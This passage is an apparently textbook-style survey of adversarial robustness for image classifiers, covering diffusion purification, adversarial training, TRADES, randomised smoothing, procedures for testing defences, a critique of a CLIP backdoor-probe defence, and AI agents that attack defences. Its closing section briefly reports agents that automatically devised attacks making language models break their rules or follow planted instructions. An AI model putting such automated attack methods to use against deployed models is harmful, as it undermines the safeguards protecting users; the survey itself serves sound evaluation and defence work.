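Adversarial training is about 17 points more accurate under attack than DiffPure and 4 points more accurate than FreqPure, based on the lower of each defence's two figures. The real gap with FreqPure is probably larger, since the attack on it used approximate gradients. Both purifiers are more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images.

Purification did better on ImageNet at first. In 2023, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training and 42.15% for their own purifier. Nie and colleagues had claimed 44.39% for DiffPure with a wider network, but Kassis and colleagues later reduced its accuracy with that network to 29.69% under majority voting.

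Purification takes far more computation to run than adversarial training, though no one appears to have compared the two at equal total computation. An adversarially trained network classifies an image in one pass. DiffPure first needs up to 100 passes through the denoiser, and Nie and colleagues call it unsuitable for real-time use. Lee and Kim's purifier cleans each image in eight rounds with 470 denoising steps in total, and combines ten such runs, so classifying one image takes 4,700 denoiser passes. Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, but the network only has to be trained once.

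Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training doesn't reliably help. Nie and colleagues reported that it raised robust accuracy. But when Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, its accuracy under PGD fell from 69.03% to 58.24%, and more noise lowered it to 52.97%. Wang and colleagues also found that purification usually made such networks less robust.

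Purification may still have an advantage against kinds of attack that a network was not trained to resist. DiffPure, which is not designed specifically for L2 attacks, kept 74.49% accuracy per run under Wang and colleagues' attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. A network of the same size that was adversarially trained for L2 changes, with extra data, kept 82.32%. A comparison with a network trained only for L∞ changes would be fairer. DiffPure originally showed a large lead over such networks, but that evidence relied on the adjoint gradient, which later tests showed to be unreliable.

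## Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

So far, adversarial training has mostly served as the standard that other defences fail to beat. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image, which makes it possible to prove that no small change can alter the result. Both have largely remained robust, but they make the classifier less accurate on unaltered images and protect mainly against one chosen kind of change.

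### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E[max L(x + δ, s; θ)], with the maximum over every δ that satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the list of the network's weights and E is the average over the training images. The inner problem is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss at this worst change falls. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10:

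1. Take a batch of training images and start from a random change to each, within 8/255.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Compute the training loss with the resulting images and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new adversarial examples against the new weights.

An invented linear classifier shows how this moves the decision boundary. It separates cats from dogs using 401 pixels. One strong pixel averages 0.2 above mid-grey in cats and 0.2 below in dogs. The other 400 are faint, averaging only 0.02 above or below. Each pixel varies randomly between images with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.03.

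| Pixels used | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 401, with equal weights | 98% | 17% |
| Only the strong pixel | 84% | 80% |

The faint pixels are very informative together, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on them. But the attacker can change each one by more than the 0.02 that makes it informative. Adversarial training therefore teaches the classifier to ignore them, which makes it robust but lowers its ordinary accuracy by 14 points.

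### Why stronger attacks have not broken it

An adversarially trained network has the same layers as an ordinary one, with no random step, rounding or altered scores to disrupt the gradient. An attacker can run unmodified PGD on it, and stronger attacks find few adversarial examples that PGD missed. Bartoldson and colleagues say that accuracy under 40 steps of PGD is usually only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the measured robustness of ordinary adversarial training was 47% in early 2018 and 44% under AutoAttack two years later.

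Adversarial training depends on a training attack that works, as the k-WTA case showed. Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step saves computation but can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way at ε = 4/255 kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained the same way at 8/255 had 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. A modified single-step method reached 42.43% under attack.

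Training for too long can also reduce robust accuracy on test images, a problem called robust overfitting. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the 100th pass through the data and then fell. Additional training images reduce robust overfitting.

### The TRADES loss

A network can fail a robustness test in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but change its answer under attack. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, has a separate term for each:

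L(x, s) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), with the maximum over every permitted x′

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of pᵢ(x) · log(pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x′)) over all classes, and it is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose a cat image gets probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and an attack changes both to 0.5. The first term of the loss is then 0.22 and the divergence is 0.19. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total loss is 1.19.

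The second term penalises the network for changing its answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and a larger β puts more weight on stability relative to ordinary accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, so TRADES networks still need careful testing.

### RobustBench and progress since 2018

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, to show the lowest known robust accuracy for each network. It excludes randomised defences and those that run an optimisation while classifying, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Diffusion purifiers are therefore absent, and the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training.

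The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack. The figures up to 2020 come from RobustBench, the 2024 figures from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the rest from Huang and colleagues. Network sizes are approximate.

| Year | Network | Weights (millions) | Extra training images | Unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
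| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | Real photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | Real photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 365 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2026 | ViT-B/2 | 86 | 50 million synthetic | 95.13 | 72.03 |

Much of the improvement comes from extra data. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.96% with one million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million, although the second network also trained for longer.

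*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the RobustBench leaders as of July 2026. The 2024 network with MeanSparse added is first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy. A stronger attack removed MeanSparse's gain, as described earlier, so 73.71% is a better estimate of the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard. A Swin-L network with MeanSparse is first on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, with 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.12% under AutoAttack. Of the 30 ImageNet networks, 29 used no additional training data.

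The Swin-L design has about 197 million weights. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 79.7% and 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse, on a sample of 1,000 images. That network was trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD.

The newest RobustBench entry in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024. In later work, Huang and colleagues add a second training signal to TRADES. For each adversarial image, they train the network to bring its internal features closer to those that a diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the original. This raised the ViT-B/2's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. They use the diffusion model only during training, so it adds nothing to the finished classifier that could mask its gradients.

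### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one formula gives the loss as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, which is as far as scaling alone could go.

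Matching human performance would be impractical, since it would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors of the time. The best network in the study took over 10²¹. A better balance between network size and data does help. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, beating the earlier 267-million-weight network without using more computation for training.

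To compare the best network with people, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled it and got about 64% right. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

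This suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large for such small images, and that 100% is the wrong target. But the study was small, and the attack targeted the network rather than the participants. The human result is close to the predicted plateau of 90%, but that plateau was extrapolated far beyond any network the team trained.

Later studies found larger differences between robust networks and people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) changed random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular class, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 250 for the most robust networks and 10 for real photographs. Even for the robust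 networks, most of these images still looked like noise. Across 18 networks, greater robustness was correlated with fewer directions, but this doesn't show which causes which.

Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time. This is not very informative, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks must match each person's choice. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

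### What adversarial training costs and leaves exposed

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the robust networks were also less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

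Robustness to one kind of change also transfers only partly to others. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, trained only against L∞ changes, kept 69.78% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. A network of the same size trained against L2 changes kept 82.32% in the test described in the previous section. Specialising further can make this worse, as when a modified version of the 2023 network gained 0.38 points against L∞ attacks but lost 1.07 against L2 attacks.

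Changes outside both norms can do more damage, as with the pixel-shifting attack that gave the earlier figure of 4.8%. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks against changes in structure but not in colour. A larger budget is enough to defeat the defence even in the norm used for training, as in the DUCAT tests, where accuracy was 0.39% at 32/255.

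### Randomised smoothing

However strong the attack, these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. It starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is random and independent for each pixel value, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the probability that f gives the most common class to a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

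R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p₁, which gives a simpler and more cautious radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁)

If σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of noisy copies "cat", R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the runner-up label is known to get at most 5% of them, the first formula gives R = 0.73.

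The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. For a given p₁, the "cat" votes fall fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to this movement, with "cat" on one side and another class on the other. To give "cat" 90% of the votes, that boundary must lie 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the image, so the attacker must move the cloud by 0.64 to reduce the vote to 50%. Because this is the worst case, the bound holds for any f with the same p₁, however complicated.

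Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use the standard procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower limit for p₁ that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
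4. If the limit is above 0.5, use it to compute R. Otherwise, give no answer.

With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the limit is about 0.89, so the certified radius is 0.61 instead of 0.64. Even a unanimous vote gives a limit of 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. More noise raises this cap but makes the images harder to classify.

### Diffusion models as the first step

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images. The first version of smoothing therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. A later version places a denoiser in front of it, and in 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and others used a diffusion model for this:

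1. Add noise of strength σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion model's noise level that matches σ, and rescale the image to suit. With σ = 0.5, the α from the previous section is 0.8.
3. Remove all the predicted noise in one step.
4. Classify the result, and repeat for the other noisy copies.

DiffPure also uses a diffusion model as its denoiser, and attacks through that denoiser succeeded. Such attacks can't break the certificate in denoised smoothing, because the smoothing theorem treats the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier f and holds for any f. A poor denoiser only shrinks the certified radii or makes the smoothed classifier refuse to answer more often.

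The denoiser can still produce an image that differs from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. Training the classifier on denoised images helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues also use gradients to find noise that makes the denoised images especially misleading, then train the classifier on those images. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the percentage of test images that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

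| Method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing (2019) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019) | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser, unmodified classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

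The new method leads only at the two larger radii, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 75.2%. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report certified accuracies of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 500 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, so chance could account for differences of several points. They also used the same modest CIFAR-10 classifier for their smoothing comparisons, so a larger one might do better.

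*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested another variant on ImageNet. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### What the certificate promises

A certificate applies to one image. It guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence, that no change with an L2 norm below R alters the smoothed classifier's answer, regardless of what the attacker knows or how much computation they use. It also helps when someone may already have altered the image. If that image has a radius of 0.6 and the alteration was smaller than 0.6, the classifier gives the original the same label.

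The certificate applies to the majority vote over all possible noise, not to the base classifier used on its own, and that vote can be consistently wrong about the label. A real system counts a limited number of votes, so it may refuse to answer or, rarely, get the majority wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set doesn't certify new images, each of which needs its own 10,100 classifications.

Changes such as rotations usually have L2 norms too large for the guarantee to cover, as do many small L∞ changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5. A radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ change only up to about 2.3/255. The best certified accuracy at that radius in the table is 63.4%, whereas Huang and colleagues' ViT-B/2 kept 91.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. The true gap in robustness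 may be smaller, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

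## How to test a claim of robustness

Most defences have no certificate like that of randomised smoothing, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the attacks were. Three surveys between 2017 and 2020 attacked published defences again and found that nearly all the original tests were too weak.

### Three surveys of published defences

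Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for recognising and rejecting adversarial images, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. Six of these detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. Against these attacks, five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could evade every detector with changes too small to see.

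One of these attacks nearly led to the wrong conclusion about a detector's robustness. The detector runs the network about 30 times, dropping different activations at random, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first merged the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the attack's failure to the detector's score, which depends on softmax probabilities. As with cross-entropy in the Carlini-Wagner attack, no single constant could balance the terms of the loss.

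So Carlini and Wagner dropped the score from the loss and attacked many fixed copies of the network, each with different activations missing, until the copies agreed on the wrong label, which also makes the variation small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but if they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was robust. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times larger, though they were still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

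Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven results, for stochastic activation pruning, rested on the faulty re-implementation described earlier, but a corrected attack later confirmed it. The other two defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, were as robust as claimed, though the claim for the variant was only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015.

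Defense-GAN, the partly defeated defence, replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence doesn't always find the closest image, and its errors interfered with the attack. Its remaining accuracy therefore comes more from this imperfect search than from the idea behind the defence.

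According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, taking only one wherever they expected several to fail in the same way. With existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the claimed figures, mostly to the level of a baseline model. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

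We can't use these thirteen failures to estimate what share of comparable defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas. A random sample with the same result would have implied with 95% confidence that at least 79% fail, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. They did report every defence they had selected, so they didn't choose by result. The two earlier surveys are closer to complete counts, but one covers only the first detection papers, and the other, by Athalye and colleagues, covers only one year's conference and leaves out defences with proofs.

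The surveys suggest that neither passing peer review nor surviving an adaptive attack by its own designers is good evidence that a defence works. Breaking a defence doesn't show that its underlying idea is worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes progress on small perturbations as slow and often held back by poor testing.

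### Principles for designing an attack

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with an attack close to plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when that fails, since it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed. Their other advice is mostly about what to attack and which loss to use.

Where possible, the attack should cover the whole pipeline, including any filter or other processing before the classifier, as one attack on the sparse Fourier defence did.

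A complicated defence often depends on one or two parts, which can be easier to attack alone than the whole defence. One of the thirteen defences is a generative classifier with an encoder and two decoders. For each class, it draws ten random codes for the image, computes four different scores from each code and combines them into a logit. A detector then rejects images with unusual class probabilities. The designers' attacks failed to reduce accuracy to zero even at ε = 0.5 on MNIST, which suggested that the attacks were flawed. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that some of the four scores would matter more than others, and that an image that fooled the classifier would need only slight changes to get past the detector.

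They also found a weakness by accident. Trying a few thousand random changes per image reduced MNIST accuracy below 50%, because the defence's scores varied so much between runs that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image until the defence made a mistake. Drawing more codes would fix this but make every classification slower. The errors looked like a lack of robustness to noise and could easily have been mistaken for a successful attack on the classifier, so they went on to look for adversarial examples that worked reliably.

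The choice of loss needs the most care. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. A tester can check this by asking whether maximizing the loss would guarantee a successful attack. Cross-entropy fails this check against a detector that rejects overconfident answers, because a high enough loss gets the image rejected. It also fails against DUCAT's dummy classes, as described earlier.

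Even a consistent loss may be hard to maximise by following gradients. The attacker can then switch to a query attack or average the gradient over a wider area, as the attack on k-Winners-Take-All did.

Designers who combine their defence with adversarial training should compare the result with adversarial training alone. The combination can be worse if the training attack is weak, and sometimes the new defence adds nothing. PixelDefend, an early purifier, was reported to give an ordinary network 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made the network no more robust.

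### A testing procedure

The surveys and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues suggest the following procedure.

1. **State a claim that an attack could refute.** It should say what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy within an L∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. If the defence relies on a secret, attackers must not be able to extract it by sending queries. A fixed vector added to every output fails this condition, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one.
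2. **Finish the defence before the final attack.** An attack on an earlier version may miss weaknesses that a later change introduced. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which researchers should use only once their model is complete.
3. **Plot accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero.** The curve should start at the accuracy on unaltered images and never rise. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace the picture with one of another class, so a curve that levels off above zero means that the attack is failing.
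4. **Run each attack until more effort stops helping.** Testers should increase the number of steps and restart from new random points, which Tramèr and colleagues say often lowers accuracy by 10% or more. A defence earns no credit for slowing the attacker down. If an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one, the network is no more robust.
5. **Compare gradient attacks with query and transfer attacks.** Gradient attacks that do worse than the others need repair. Query attacks matter most when transfer from a separately trained network is poor.
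6. **Count the worst result for each image.** Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but only 30% of the images survive both.
7. **Use more than one dataset, and report false alarms for detectors.** One detector in the 2017 survey judged how closely an image's internal features resembled those of training images. It made attacks on MNIST harder, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial images as more normal than the originals. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images.
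8. **Release the code and the trained network.** Others can then test the actual defence instead of rebuilding it. The designers of seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 survey did not release their code, whereas all thirteen defences in the 2020 survey had code that was public or available on request.

Steps 3 to 5 can reveal gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, and each one occurred in a defence described here.

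| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | More steps should help the attacker | Trans-defense without its second training stage |
| A transfer or query attack does better than a gradient attack | The gradient attack has more information | Stochastic activation pruning |
| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole image | Error-correcting codes at ε = 0.5 |
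| Random changes succeed where gradients fail | Gradients should beat guessing | The generative classifier |
| A larger budget doesn't raise success | It permits everything that a smaller one does | Pruning with scaled logits |

Some researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this because the signs miss some cases of masking, particularly in defences that add random noise to the network. The signs also may not reveal a mistaken objective, like the one that hid DUCAT's weakness from AutoAttack.

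A more direct check, proposed by Zimmermann, Brendel and others in 2022, is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. The tester draws random altered versions of an image within the budget and replaces the network's last layer with a two-class layer. The tester trains this layer to give one label to the original image and the other to at least one altered version near the edge of the budget, so the modified network has an adversarial example. If the attack can't find it, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence of robustness. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Passing doesn't guarantee that an attack is strong enough, since the planted example may be easier to find than the real ones.

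In the same year, Pintor and others looked for signs of failure in the attack's own records. The gradients may be zero, or the loss may still be improving when the attack stops. An attack may also find an adversarial example and then return a later image that does not fool the model. Each problem has its own remedy, such as a different loss, more steps or saving the best image so far. Unlike a single accuracy figure, which shows only the outcome, these checks can help a tester repair the attack.

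### An exercise with a defence for CLIP

A defence from September 2026 shows how to apply this advice. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They change the weights of one layer so that the typical shift an attack causes in its activations produces a strong signal, the probe response. The defence then works in three steps:

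1. Measure the probe response p, and classify the image as usual if p is below 1.93.
2. Otherwise, alter the image by up to 4/255 to repair it. Two gradient steps move its representation away from where it started, and a third moves it towards the activations typical of ordinary images.
3. Classify the repaired image.

Across 16 image collections, average accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%. On ImageNet it reached 39.6%, compared with 60.3% on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which maximises

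L(x′, s) − β · max(p(x′) − 1.93, 0)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the modified network, and the second penalises the attacker for setting off the probe. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for different values of β.

| β | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 34.7 |

Knowing about the probe helps the attacker, but the heaviest penalty helps less than a moderate one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large β weakens the attack, which fits the rise in accuracy without the defence.

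An invented example shows why β is hard to choose. Image A has a loss of 8 and a probe response of 11.93, which is 10 above the threshold, so the defence flags it and may repair it. Image B has a loss of 3, the wrong label and a response below the threshold, so it succeeds. With β = 0.1, A scores 8 − 1 = 7 and B scores 3, so the loss is inconsistent because it ranks an image that may fail above one that succeeds. With β = 1, A scores 8 − 10 = −2 and B correctly ranks higher. But the larger penalty also makes the loss harder to maximise. It can dominate the gradient whenever the response is above the threshold, and the attack then uses many of its ten steps to lower the response and has few left to change the label.

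Carlini and Wagner attacked the feature-based detector in two stages, each of which can use its own constant. The first stage fools the classifier, and the second changes the resulting image until the detector accepts it. An attack could instead match the internal activations of an ordinary image from a different class, as the attack on "The Odds are Odd" did, to aim for a wrong label and a normal probe response at the same time.

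The adaptive attack also leaves out the repair step. An attacker can succeed either by not triggering the probe or by triggering it with an image that is still misclassified after the repair. For the second, the attacker could compute gradients through all three repair steps or use BPDA. An image should count as robust only if it survives both the attack that avoids the probe and the one that triggers it.

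An attack on this defence should concentrate on the two steps that move the representation away from its starting point. In the defence's own results, average robust accuracy was only 22.3% without them, so an adversarial image that survived them would defeat most of the protection.

The published figures already show signs that the attacks were too weak. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was higher under attack (22.4%) than on unaltered images (20.7%). A competent attack would not raise accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. On ImageNet, seven further attacks with 50 steps and a budget of 4/255 left accuracy between 34.6% and 42.4%. Every image that fails at 1/255 also fails at 4/255, so the adaptive result at 1/255 means that accuracy at 4/255 is at most 27.2%. All seven attacks therefore overestimated robustness by at least seven percentage points.

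Further tests should use more steps, random restarts and a different β for each image where that helps. They should also include a query attack on the complete system, because the "AutoAttack" in these experiments was only the targeted APGD component, without Square Attack. The designers deserve credit for publishing an adaptive attack that lowered their defence's accuracy. The defence's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 is at most 27.2%, and an attack through the repair step could lower that figure further.

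### Can AI agents do the testing?

Designing such attacks takes expert time, which is one reason weak tests are common. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they examined. Researchers have since used AI agents to test that conclusion.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which a language model has to break published defences by itself. They started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code could not be made to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clear, simple exercises for a course.

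The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a set budget. It can write and run programs and check its progress. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the unaltered ones. This standard is fairly demanding for the attacker, but a broken defence may still keep some robustness. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack doesn't definitively break the original defence, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

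Their agent worked in four stages, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Break it with an iterative attack | 11 |

Many failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Other failures were more like the mistakes human testers make. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. The models never found the right remedy for masked gradients.

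*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in the version presented later that year at the ICML conference. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Progress on the exercises did not predict progress on the real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79% compared with 75%), but more than twice as many of the real defences (30% compared with 13%).

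The 37% is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because models have become much better at long programming tasks and no results for 2026 models on this benchmark appear to be public. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and improved algorithms for attacking language models without human help. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods for making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. Those attacks don't target image classifiers, but the research process is similar.

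The claim from 2020 still holds for fixed programs such as AutoAttack, because no preset list of attacks can cover every new design. An agent can automate the work by reading each defence's code and writing a different attack each time. The 2025 results already contradict the broader reading that every adaptive attack needs a human expert, although agents still failed on most real defences.

Designers can have agents attack a defence before publishing it. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. If an agent finds adversarial images, anyone can confirm the result by checking that the changes are within the budget and running the defence on the images. If it finds none, the designers have learned much less, because the agent may have failed because of an old software library rather than the defence.
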